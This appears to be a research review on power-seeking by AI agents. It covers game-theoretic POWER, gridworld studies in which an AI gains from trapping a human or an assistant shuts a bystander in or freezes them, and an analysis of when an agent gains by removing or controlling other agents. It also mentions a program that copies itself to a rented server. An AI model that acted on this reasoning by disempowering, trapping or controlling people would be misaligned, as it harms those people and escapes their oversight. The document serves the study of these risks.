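Suppose an agent and a town share 10 units of energy. The agent needs 3 units and the town needs 6, and each side's reward is the fraction of its needs that it meets. If the agent takes everything, its reward is 1 and the town's is 0. If the agent takes only 3 units, both sides get a reward of 1. The stock of energy is the same in both cases, but the total reward is twice as high in the second.

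Even if both sides always want more, the game need not be constant-sum. Suppose two sides divide 16 units of energy, and each values its share at the square root of the amount, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An even split is worth about 2.8 to each side. A fight that gives each a 50% chance of winning everything is worth only 2, so both prefer the split. If each unit were worth the same to them, the fight and the split would be equally good, and the game would be constant-sum. But if the fight destroyed 4 units, both would prefer the split again.

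So a fixed stock leads to complete conflict only if neither side can ever have enough, neither cares about avoiding risk, and fighting uses up none of the stock. A single-minded collector of energy might meet the first two conditions, but people usually don't, since most would rather have a secure living than an even chance of owning everything or nothing.

The sum of different players' rewards also depends on the units used for each player. Multiplying all of one player's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change that player's preferences, so it leaves the game strategically the same. If Alice gets 100 for a win at matching pennies instead of 1, she and Bob have the same reasons for acting as before. But their rewards now add up to either 100 or 1, so the game is no longer constant-sum, and their total POWER at equilibrium is 50.5. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* proposes calling a game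 "completely adversarial" if no possible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. This definition doesn't depend on the units.

A game in which both sides can lose may better describe conflict between people and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model it as something close to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that trade becomes more attractive than war. This proposal would make no sense in a constant-sum game, which has no gains from trade.

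In a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives each player a POWER of 1. When both cooperate, each has a POWER of 3, because either could get 3 by defecting, which also gives each a reason to stop cooperating. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player three times as much POWER as mutual defection, without reducing the other's.

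### Measuring how far goals agree

One commenter asked whether power-scarcity holds in games that aren't constant-sum. Stavrianos answered that he and Turner conjectured that it does but had proved only the constant-sum case. They also suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of each player's best-case POWER.

Without some assumption about coordination, that suspicion is false. Suppose two players each get 10 if they both choose door B, 1 if they both choose door A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose A, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, even though the best case is 10. Players who want exactly the same thing can therefore still have little power if they are stuck in a bad equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that players with a common reward may compete over a shared resource.

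A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), set out to define how closely the players' goals agree in any game and then to relate this to the scarcity of POWER. It considers several measures. One is the covariance of the players' payoffs, which shows whether they tend to rise and fall together. But this is always 0 if nobody chooses at random, even when the players' goals are directly opposed. The post's preferred measure is

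α = (highest total payoff in any single outcome) − (sum of each player's highest possible payoff)

α is the highest total payoff the group can reach minus the total if every player could get their own best payoff at once. It is 0 if one outcome is best for everyone and negative otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is 4 and each player's best payoff is 3, so α is 4 − 6 = −2. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, α is 0 − 2 = −2.

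The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies therefore get the same score, although only in the prisoner's dilemma can both players gain by cooperating. The post describes this as a coincidence caused by the sizes of the payoffs. The score does depend heavily on those sizes, since matching pennies gets an α of −1 if the payoffs are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. According to the post, adding one hugely beneficial but implausible outcome, such as winning the lottery, can also change α drastically.

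The follow-up doesn't claim to have found the single correct measure, and it lists the connection with the scarcity of POWER among its open questions. So the second half of the plan, to extend the theorem beyond complete conflict, remained undone.

Turner also asked other researchers how to measure alignment between two players, and he considers the problem solved by an answer from Vanessa Kosoy. Her measure takes Alice's strategy as given and asks where Bob's strategy puts Alice between the worst and the best that he could do for her:

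(Alice's expected payoff − the worst Bob could give her) ÷ (the best he could give her − the worst)

If Alice cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the measure is 1 if Bob cooperates and 0 if he defects. Changing the units of Alice's payoffs doesn't change it. The measure is undefined when Bob can't affect her payoff, as at the equilibrium of matching pennies. It depends on how Bob's actions affect Alice, not on how similar their goals are, so we can't use it by itself to predict when players with partly similar goals will compete for power.

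Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games that AI agents play on behalf of people. They put the players' payoffs on a common scale before comparing them, so the comparison doesn't depend on each player's units. They also distinguish how similar the players' preferences are from how capable the players are, and show that a shortfall in either can lead to bad outcomes for the people. But they measure people's welfare rather than anyone's POWER.

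One of their examples shows that POWER can behave very differently in a game with mixed motives. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both choose the motorway, and by 2 if both choose the beach road. When both are on the motorway, each gets 3 and neither gains by switching, so each has a POWER of 3. If one moves to the beach road, its payoff falls to 2, but its POWER stays at 3 because it could go back. The other car's POWER rises to 6, so total POWER increases from 6 to 9 without either car losing any.

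An agent can also lose power when its goals don't completely conflict with those of other agents. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows this in small simulated worlds, where an assistant that tries to increase its user's empowerment sometimes reduces a bystander's. This happens even though the assistant's goal doesn't involve the bystander and the user can gain empowerment without anyone losing it.

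## What have simulations with several agents found?

The constant-sum theorem covers only players whose goals directly conflict. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents with unrelated goals. One agent stands for a person and the other for a powerful AI system. They move around a *gridworld*, a small map of square cells. At each step, both agents act at the same time, and each can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell.

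### One agent learns before the other

A state of this world is a pair of positions, one for each agent, so a grid of three by three cells has 81 states. Each agent's goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. For each pair of goals, the experiment has three stages:

1. The AI moves at random while the human learns an optimal policy for its own goal.
2. The human keeps that policy from then on, and the AI learns the best response to it.
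3. Both agents follow the policies they have learned, and the experimenters calculate how much reward each can expect from every state.

Each agent's POWER in a state is an average over many pairs of goals. The formula is the same as Turner and colleagues', except that the total reward V is now what the agent can expect to collect in the third stage.

The human learns alone first because it represents a person who adapted to the natural world before anyone built the AI. It then stops learning because the experimenters assume that a powerful AI would learn so much faster that people would seem not to learn at all. This order also prevents a state from having several values of POWER, which could happen if both agents had to respond optimally to each other, because a game can have several Nash equilibria.

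Stavrianos and Turner define a player's POWER as the best the player could do against the others' strategies. The AI's POWER here still fits that definition, but the human's POWER is only what it gets from a policy it learned for a different world. A human with low POWER may therefore have good options that it fails to take.

The experimenters compare two correlations, both between −1 and 1. The *goal correlation* measures how strongly the two agents' rewards for the same state tend to be high or low together. The *POWER correlation* measures the same thing for their POWER across all the states. If the POWER correlation is negative, states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

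### Shared and unrelated goals on a small grid

When both agents have the same goal, the set-up gives them the same POWER in every state, because they move together and always receive equal rewards. Both have the most POWER when they are both in the centre of the grid, where each has the most moves available. The human has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.9206) than when these positions are reversed (0.9139), because the AI uses the freedom to move more effectively on the human's behalf than the human does.

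If the goals are unrelated, the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The human has less POWER if the AI is in the centre too, but still more than it would have in a corner. The AI also has more POWER in the centre, but the human's position barely affects the AI's POWER. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is about −0.5.

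Harris and simonsdsuo call this result *instrumental misalignment by default*. They expect agents in this situation to compete on average, even though neither agent's goal opposes the other's.

A simpler case, in which agents care only about the next step, helps explain the result. Suppose the human can move to either of two cells. If the AI is stuck in one place, the human chooses between two states with independent random rewards, and the better one gives an average reward of 2/3. If the AI can also move to either of two cells, the human has to choose its own cell without knowing which of two states it will end up in. It does best by choosing the cell with the higher average reward, and its expected reward drops to 37/60, or about 0.62.

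The AI doesn't have this problem, because it has learned the human's policy and so knows where the human will go. With two cells to choose from, it can expect 2/3 no matter how many moves the human has. So the human loses POWER when the AI has more options, even though the AI isn't trying to hinder the human. A human that could learn the AI's new policy would get 2/3 again, as long as the AI stuck to that policy.

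The result also depends on what the agents' goals depend on. On the small grid, the agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so neither can block the other. They affect each other only because the rewards depend on both positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a different set of rewards even if the human stays still. If each agent's goal depended only on its own position, neither could help or harm the other, and the POWER correlation across the 81 states would be exactly 0.

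Drawing the goals at random therefore gives each agent strong but arbitrary preferences about where the other one stands, rather than making it indifferent. Some real goals are like this, such as those of two cooks sharing a small kitchen. But the program that copied itself to a rented server to continue its work might have no preference about where anyone was, as long as they didn't interfere with the server.

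### Partly shared goals

The experimenters also tested partly aligned goals by giving the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals the rest of the time. The goal correlation equals that probability. As it rises from 0 to 1, the POWER correlation rises from about −0.5 to 1. The POWER correlation reaches 0 when the goal correlation is about 0.2, so the human has to make some effort to align the AI's goals with the human's before their POWER stops conflicting.

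The figure of 0.2 is specific to this way of mixing goals. It means the AI has a one-in-five chance of wanting exactly what the human wants and otherwise has an unrelated goal. An AI that always shared a few of the human's preferences could have the same goal correlation but a different POWER correlation.

A high goal correlation doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If the two agents agree about almost every state, but the AI's favourite is the one the human likes least, the AI will head for that state and bring the human there too. The experimenters point this out and conclude that the correlation wouldn't be a useful measure of alignment in any real application.

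The POWER correlation can be misleading in a similar way, because two agents can have a positive correlation and still compete over particular things. For example, two friends who play the building game Minecraft together may both benefit from most of what either builds, so their POWER would tend to rise and fall together, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

### Blocking a corridor in a larger maze

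Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 states, and kept their goals unrelated. They compared short-sighted agents (discount rate 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99). In earlier single-agent runs, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, where it had many immediate moves, while a far-sighted agent had the most near the middle of the maze, where no cell was very far away.

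They also added a rule that the agents can't be in the same cell at once. This leaves 930 states and lets the agents get in each other's way. The table gives the POWER correlation in each case.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents can share a cell, the correlation is closer to 0 for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones. One might have expected far-sighted agents to compete more, since their POWER is concentrated in a few central cells.

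The rule against sharing has opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they are next to each other, because each blocks one of the other's moves. Both therefore benefit from staying apart, and this common interest makes the correlation less negative.

In two of the states, for example, the human is in the same cell, while the AI is either in the corridor next to the human or at a junction, where it has more moves. When the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction. The one-step calculation gives similar figures. A human with four possible moves can expect about 0.67 if the AI has three moves and 0.65 if it has four, so most of the difference seems to come from the AI being harder to predict. When the agents can't share a cell, the human's POWER is lower with the AI in the corridor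 (0.640), where it is now in the way, than with it at the junction (0.651).

Far-sighted agents can use the rule to trap each other. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an agent standing at the entrance can keep the other one inside. The AI has the most POWER when it is two steps away from being able to do this and the human is in one of two cells where it could be trapped. The human has much less POWER in those cells, which is why the correlation falls from −0.32 to −0.45.

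The AI presumably benefits because its rewards depend on both its own position and the human's, and a trapped human can't easily move the pair out of a state that rewards the AI highly. But to trap the human, the AI has to stay at the entrance and give up most of its own freedom of movement. Its POWER is higher when it could trap the human but hasn't. The experimenters were surprised that this option started to matter fairly abruptly, at discount rates somewhere above 0.9.

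### A human that can't respond

The blocked corridor is the closest these experiments come to disempowerment. The AI would gain from being able to restrict the human's movements, even though its goal isn't opposed to the human's and nobody is trying to switch it off. But the result concerns how much each position is worth to each agent, not how often the AI actually traps the human. The correlations also weight every state equally, including states the agents would rarely visit.

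The correlations also don't measure how large the changes in POWER are. In the example of the corridor and the junction, the AI's position changes the human's POWER by only about 4% when the agents can share a cell. And if the AI's arrival had lowered the human's POWER by the same amount in every state, the correlation would have been the same. So we can't tell from a negative correlation whether the human is worse off overall than before the AI started learning.

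The human can't adapt to the AI, bargain with it or punish it for blocking the corridor. This makes conflict look worse than it might be, because a person who noticed the AI's habits would stay out of the dead end. The maze also has no action that removes an agent, and a trapped human is free again as soon as the AI moves away. That makes conflict look milder, because an AI that could lock the corridor and leave wouldn't have to give up its own freedom to keep the human there.

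The experimenters discuss several of these problems. They consider their model useful for the extreme case in which the AI learns far faster than people, but not for the period before that. One reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still fight over resources if each thought only its own survival could guarantee success. The experimenters answered that their model was of little help with this question, because in it the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy and the human never considers that the AI exists.

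Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to report only a handful in detail. They think instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but add that they could be wrong and that this would be good news. Two of their modelling choices might also have affected the results. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards, while real rewards are often sparser, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. In early tests, the human was also easier to exploit if it had trained alongside an AI that moved in a fixed pattern instead of at random.

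### Empowerment is not POWER

The AI in the maze increases its own POWER. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, study an AI assistant that tries to increase somebody else's control over the world. (The paper is the original version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.)

Their measure of control is empowerment, which comes from information theory:

empowerment(s) = maximum of I(actions; state after T steps)

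I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that a person's actions reveal about where they will be T steps later. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. Someone who has to leave a hall through one of four doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With two doors it is 1 bit, and with one door it is 0.

POWER has different values because it depends on how good the outcomes are. With uniform random rewards and rooms that the person never leaves, it would be 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2 in these three cases. The last value is above zero because even a prisoner with no choices gets the cell's reward. Making all the rooms more pleasant would raise the person's POWER but not their empowerment.

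Some researchers like empowerment as an objective for assistants because an assistant can increase it without knowing what people want. An assistant that guesses a person's goal may guess wrong and do harm, whereas giving the person more control should help with whatever the goal is. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers had tested this idea mainly with one assistant and one person, but homes and hospitals contain other people too.

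### Helping one person by blocking another

Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid, each with an assistant, a *user* it is supposed to help, and a *bystander*. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, and in some grids they have to touch a key first. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching their goal, whatever happens to the other. The game is not constant-sum even when they have the same goal, because they can stand on it together.

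The user starts in a corner, blocked in by boxes that only the assistant can move. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. It estimates the user's empowerment by simulating random moves and measuring how much the user's first move affects where the user ends up. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler objectives, based on how many positions the user can reach or how widely those positions are spread.

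They tested four versions of the assistant, each in its own grid:

- An assistant with a body could push and pull the boxes next to it. It learned to push a box into a narrow hallway, which shut the bystander in, and it never pulled the box back.
- An assistant that could only push was less help to the user but harmed the bystander to a similar degree.
- An assistant without a body could move any box on the grid, and it too reduced the bystander's empowerment.
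- The last assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more and more often as training went on.

The bystander lost empowerment in all four grids and under all four objectives, and the effects were statistically significant. The assistant received no reward for hindering the bystander. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so the freezing assistant probably learned that a bystander who stays still is less likely to get in the user's way.

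Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals to create 110 variants of the grid with the push-and-pull assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

The variants all had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant couldn't see the goals, so it had much the same reason to push the box in almost every variant. The test shows that conflicting goals aren't needed for disempowerment, which is what Yang and colleagues conclude from it. It is only weak evidence of how often disempowerment would occur in other surroundings. They acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand, that disempowerment doesn't occur in every layout, and that it requires a bottleneck such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. They started the user in a corner to make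 the contrast as strong as possible, though they think the effect could occur without this.

In the first grid, the harm was also unnecessary, because the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box into the hallway. The assistant blocked the bystander because its objective gave it no reason not to.

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected that this would not completely solve the problem, but it worked better than they predicted. In the 106 variants where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's average reward rose, but the user's fell significantly.

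They conclude that helping the user trades off against protecting the bystander. But they gave both people's empowerment equal weight, which is a strong form of concern for someone the assistant isn't there to help. Where the assistant can help the user just as well without blocking the hallway, even a very small weight for the bystander would change its choice. This remedy would still be difficult in a crowded building, because the assistant would need to know what every bystander could do.

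### When does the bystander lose?

The revised paper includes a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. It compares a trained assistant with some reference assistant. Suppose that in certain states the trained assistant can choose a *local tradeoff action*, which raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ compared with another available action. Let η be how many more of these actions it chooses than the reference assistant does. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

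bystander's loss ≥ η × δ − ε

so the bystander is sure to lose if η × δ is greater than ε. If the trained assistant makes three more such choices, each costs the bystander at least 0.5, and its other behaviour gives back at most 1, then the bystander loses at least 0.5. Closing a hallway is a local tradeoff action if it helps the user and lowers the bystander's empowerment by cutting off cells that the bystander could otherwise have reached.

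The theorem adds little to its assumption that the assistant has learned to choose harmful actions more often, which is what one would want to predict in a new environment. In practice, it is mainly useful for drawing attention to places where one agent can gain by blocking another's route. The dead-end corridor in Harris and simonsdsuo's maze is such a place, although they measured POWER instead of empowerment.

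An AI system that tried to maximise its own empowerment in these grids would have the same reason to block the hallway as an assistant working for a user. The experiments don't show that an AI system with another goal would block it. Such a system would have a reason to gain more control only where this helped with its goal, and a user who has already left the corner may have no use for an empty hallway.

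### Measuring power over another agent

POWER and empowerment are both measures of "power to". For "power over", Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much damage one agent could do to another with a single hostile move:

power of j over i = (i's expected total if everyone follows their policy) − (i's expected total if j first makes the move that is worst for i)

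After the hostile move, everyone goes back to their usual policy. If all of j's possible moves would harm i equally, j has no power over i in this sense, because j's choice makes no difference to i.

Li and Dennis train agents to maximise their reward minus a penalty of λ times the power that others have over them. In one of their games, a player can choose a risky action worth 3, which the other player could reduce to 0, or a safe action that is always worth 2. With the penalty, the risky action scores 3 − 3λ, so the safe action is better if λ is above 1/3. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each player best balances its reward against the power others have over it. To prove this, they treat the penalty as a small probability that another player becomes hostile for one move.

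The test used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks who share the same reward make soup. Each cook has a distant private pot, and both can reach a closer shared pot. The cooks make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, and eight if both use their own. But the other cook could ruin the soup in the shared pot by adding a wrong ingredient.

Cooks trained only for reward scored 104.9, and each had a total power of more than 200 over the other across the whole game. With a penalty of λ = 0.25, one of the two training methods reduced the score to 94.4 and the power to 86 over one cook and 77 over the other. In a version where mixing the wrong ingredients causes an explosion, the penalty lowered the score by a similar amount and reduced the power from over 100,000 to less than 140.

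These cooks want the same thing, and neither seeks power over the other. They gain that power because sharing a pot is efficient. The measure is based on what each cook could do to the other, whether or not the cook would do it. Pettit's view of domination similarly concerns the ability to interfere at will.

The measure covers only one hostile move at a time, so it can miss slower threats. In the maze, the AI had the most POWER when it was two steps away from being able to trap the human. A single step towards the corridor, followed by a return to its normal policy, might do the human no harm. Li and Dennis leave multi-move hostile plans to future work.

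## When would disempowering others serve most goals?

In the simulations, agents on particular maps gain from each other's confinement. Finding out how general this is requires comparing what an agent can achieve with and without other agents around, across many goals. Tarsney provides the tools for this comparison, although he uses them to study an agent's power to bring about outcomes, not its effect on others.

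### Power as a set of lotteries

In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a *decision tree*. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at others, with fixed probabilities. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies every choice the agent might face, so it gives each outcome a probability. This set of probabilities is a lottery, and Tarsney understands an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about.

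Suppose a courier's parcel can arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost. The probabilities of these outcomes are 60%, 30% and 10% by van, and 80%, 0% and 20% by drone. The courier can choose either lottery, or mix the two by tossing a coin. A train that offered 70%, 25% and 5% would add to the set of lotteries the courier can choose from.

The agent's goal gives each outcome a *utility* between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. These utilities can depend on anything about the outcome, whereas rewards in a Markov decision process add up over time. Tarsney draws the utilities at random to represent ignorance about the goal. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, that every range of utilities is possible, and that the agent is never indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally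 good, the agent tosses a coin.

One position gives more power than another by *inclusion* if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 shows that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. The agent can't do worse there, because it can still have whatever it would have chosen in the other position. For any extra lottery, some goals make that lottery better than everything in the smaller set. Those goals have a positive probability, since small changes in the utilities don't reverse the preference. Agents that gain nothing from the extra lotteries choose either position with equal probability, so random agents choose the larger set more than half the time.

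*Interiority* is more demanding, because it requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. By Proposition 2, a random agent is then practically certain to choose the larger set. Every lottery in the smaller set leaves some probability on the agent's least favourite outcome, and in the larger set the agent can shift a little of that probability to its favourite outcome. Tarsney's claim about money and energy rests on Proposition 2.

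The difference between interiority and inclusion matters when agents must give something up to gain power. Every agent with any preferences would give up at least a little for interiority, but some would give up nothing for inclusion alone, because none of the extra lotteries appeals to them. Gallow had warned that some definitions make the usefulness of power a tautology. Tarsney concedes that both proofs are elementary, but thinks their implications for sacrifices and risks are still informative.

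Few real choices satisfy either condition, since most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore tries a looser version in which the larger set only has to contain a copy of the smaller one with some outcomes swapped, much as in Turner and colleagues' proofs. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, but not necessarily more likely. In his counterexample, one option is a fixed lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other is a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is a copy of the fixed lottery with two outcomes swapped, and the second is an extra possibility. But an agent takes the fixed lottery if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the choice if it prefers the second to the first, so a random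 agent is equally likely to take either option.

### A veto or a boost

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one a random agent would choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. With a veto, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. Which power is better depends on how the agent's utilities are spread out.

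| Agent's utilities | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please. Neither kind favours any outcome in advance, so if we don't know an agent's goals, we have no reason to expect one kind more than the other. His conditions exclude distributions made up only of these extreme goals, but they allow distributions arbitrarily close to them. POWER assigns every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

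Other agents can give an agent one kind of power and deprive it of another. In an invented example, people's help gives an AI system the boost, but getting rid of them would give it the veto instead. An easy-to-please system would get rid of them and a hard-to-please one would keep them, so nobody could predict what a system would do without knowing more about its goals.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than this, whatever the agent's goal. Absolute power is an idealisation, but expected utility changes smoothly with the set of available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents would find it tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. In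 a world of many powerful agents, where no agent can hope to get close to absolute power, Tarsney expects seeking power to carry great risks and to close off desirable options, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, the theorems may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

### Can an agent do without the others?

Tarsney's argument about survival relies on inclusion. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually get others by acting. Inclusion also holds for free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

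Doing nothing is similar enough to being dead that survival is useful for a very wide range of goals. The two aren't identical, because people might, for example, keep guarding an idle machine but forget about one they had scrapped.

The same argument would work for removing other agents if an agent could do everything without them that it could do with them. But an agent can't replace what the others would have done by doing nothing. It would have to supply their labour and knowledge itself, and some goals require the others to be present, such as wanting people to go on running their own affairs. This inclusion fails if the others make even one outcome possible that the agent can't bring about alone. Permanent removal also closes that outcome for good, which is a version of Gallow's point about closed options.

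Leaving the others alone doesn't keep every outcome available either, because they may prevent some that the agent could otherwise reach. So we have to compare the outcomes they prevent with the ones they make possible.

### Blocked outcomes and joint outcomes

The following examples don't come from the literature. In each one, the agent can bring about with certainty any outcome open to it, its utilities are random, and no two outcomes are equally good.

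Suppose an agent could reach three outcomes, but another agent blocks one of them. If the first agent removes the second, it can reach all three. This helps if the blocked outcome is its favourite, which is true of 1/3 of goals. For the other 2/3, removal makes no difference.

If there is also a fourth outcome that the agent can reach only with the other agent's help, removing the other agent makes the blocked outcome reachable but the fourth one unreachable. Removal then helps 1/4 of goals, harms 1/4 and makes no difference to the remaining 1/2.

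The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes of each kind.

| Open either way | Blocked by others | Need others' help | Removal helps | Removal harms | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 2/9 |

Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" ignores ties, which are goals served equally well whether or not the others are removed. By that definition, removal serves most goals whenever the others block more outcomes than they make possible. Removal helps more than half of all goals only if the others block more outcomes than the agent can reach with them present.

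This difference matters if removing the other agent takes any effort. In the example with three outcomes, if removal takes no effort, it serves a third of goals and makes no difference to the other two thirds. If it took even a little effort, leaving the other agent alone would better serve those two thirds, a majority of goals.

An agent can also disempower another by controlling it instead of removing it. If the agent could stop the other from blocking and also force it to help, all four outcomes would be open, and inclusion would hold again. This would serve a quarter of goals better and none worse. The argument for controlling people can therefore be stronger than the argument for removing them, at least where forced help is as good as willing help. Forced help is often worse. A prisoner can dig a ditch under guard, but a frightened adviser may never point out the mistakes of the person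 they advise.

### Taking away another player's moves

Whether an agent gains from limiting another also depends on the kind of game they are playing. In a two-player constant-sum game, an agent never loses by deleting some of its opponent's options. Each of the agent's strategies guarantees it at least the payoff it would get if the opponent chose the response that is worst for the agent. Removing some of the opponent's options can't lower any of these guarantees. By the *minimax theorem*, the highest guarantee equals the agent's expected payoff at a Nash equilibrium, so that payoff can't fall either.

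In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Two good players each expect 1/2. If the opponent can't play scissors, the agent can expect 2/3 by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. If the opponent can play only rock, the agent plays paper and always wins. Stavrianos and Turner's theorem on the scarcity of POWER covers this kind of game.

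When two players share a payoff, removing one player's options can lower it. Suppose both players get 10 if they lift a piano together, and 1 if either doesn't lift. If the agent ties its partner's hands, its own payoff falls from 10 to 1. Removing an option can also help if the players are coordinating badly. The two players stuck at door A in the earlier example would both gain if one of them blocked that door for the other. But if they had already reached the best shared outcome, removing options couldn't improve it.

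Many dealings between agents fall between these extremes. In these, an agent can lose by taking away another's power to punish it. Suppose the foresters will send an agent wood worth 4 units of energy in return for tools that take 1 unit to make, and the agent delivers the tools after the wood arrives. If the foresters can punish it for not delivering them, they send the wood, and the agent gains 3 units. If the agent has already made itself immune to punishment, they expect it to keep both the wood and the tools, so they send nothing. The agent is then worse off unless it can seize the wood.

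*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a model of a superintelligent system that wants to acquire things, doesn't share human goals, and chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. The system trades when people can credibly punish theft, and trade on credit makes both sides richer. The model then weakens people's position in steps, each of which leaves them worse off. Even when people can't punish theft, they have some protection if they can move to a rival system, because a system that steals too much may drive them away.

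### Ordering a pizza

Tarsney gives an example of power that isn't rivalrous. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them prefer mushrooms and green peppers. They are also so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Given how the others would behave, each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

Each friend's power depends more on whether the others defer than on what they like. If the friends liked different toppings but accepted any suggestion, each would have as much power as before. If they all liked mushrooms and refused anything else, none of them could get anchovies. Each would be limiting the others' power, but none would gain by changing this, because none wants anchovies. An agent has a reason to disempower others only if they would otherwise stop it from getting something it wants.

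When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, Tarsney finds it plausible that power must be at least partly rivalrous. One agent has the power to get the outcome it wants only if the others lack the power to prevent it. An agent that seeks power will therefore seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He doesn't prove this, and writes that it would be valuable to study formally when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal. Turner and colleagues had left much the same question open.

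The word "partly" is important because someone whose goals conflict with yours may also contribute something you need. If two friends disagree about toppings for a 20-euro pizza and each has 12 euros, sending one home ends the disagreement but leaves neither able to buy the pizza. In one grid from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, two people competed for only part of the help an assistant could give. The assistant that served both helped the user less than one devoted to the user alone, but both people still had more empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

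### Four conditions

These comparisons suggest that an agent has a reason to disempower others when four conditions hold:

1. Its goal conflicts with what they want.
2. They are able to block it, and they won't give way.
3. It would lose little of what they make possible.
4. It has an affordable way to disempower them.

Disempowering others would serve most goals only if all four conditions held for most goals. The theorems about shutdown don't establish this. An operator who can shut the agent down, or a permanent threat of shutdown, makes the second condition true for many goals, but neither implies that the agent could easily do without the operator.

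People can block an agent without resisting it. If they live on land that it could use for solar panels, it can't cover the land with panels while they remain there.

### Would people still matter to a far more capable system?

Bales suggests that the argument for AI control over people depends on a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A system below the zone is too weak to take control, while one above it may have little reason to, because it may have little to fear from people and little use for their labour. The zone might not exist if every system able to control people is already too strong to need to. If it does exist, a system might disempower people while passing through it and leave them alone afterwards.

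In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) is less optimistic about what happens once AI systems no longer need people. Mohseni models people and an AI population bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The AI population has its own goal, and in the simplest case it doesn't care about people at all. Mohseni asks when the two sides can reach an agreement that leaves people at least as well off as they were before AI.

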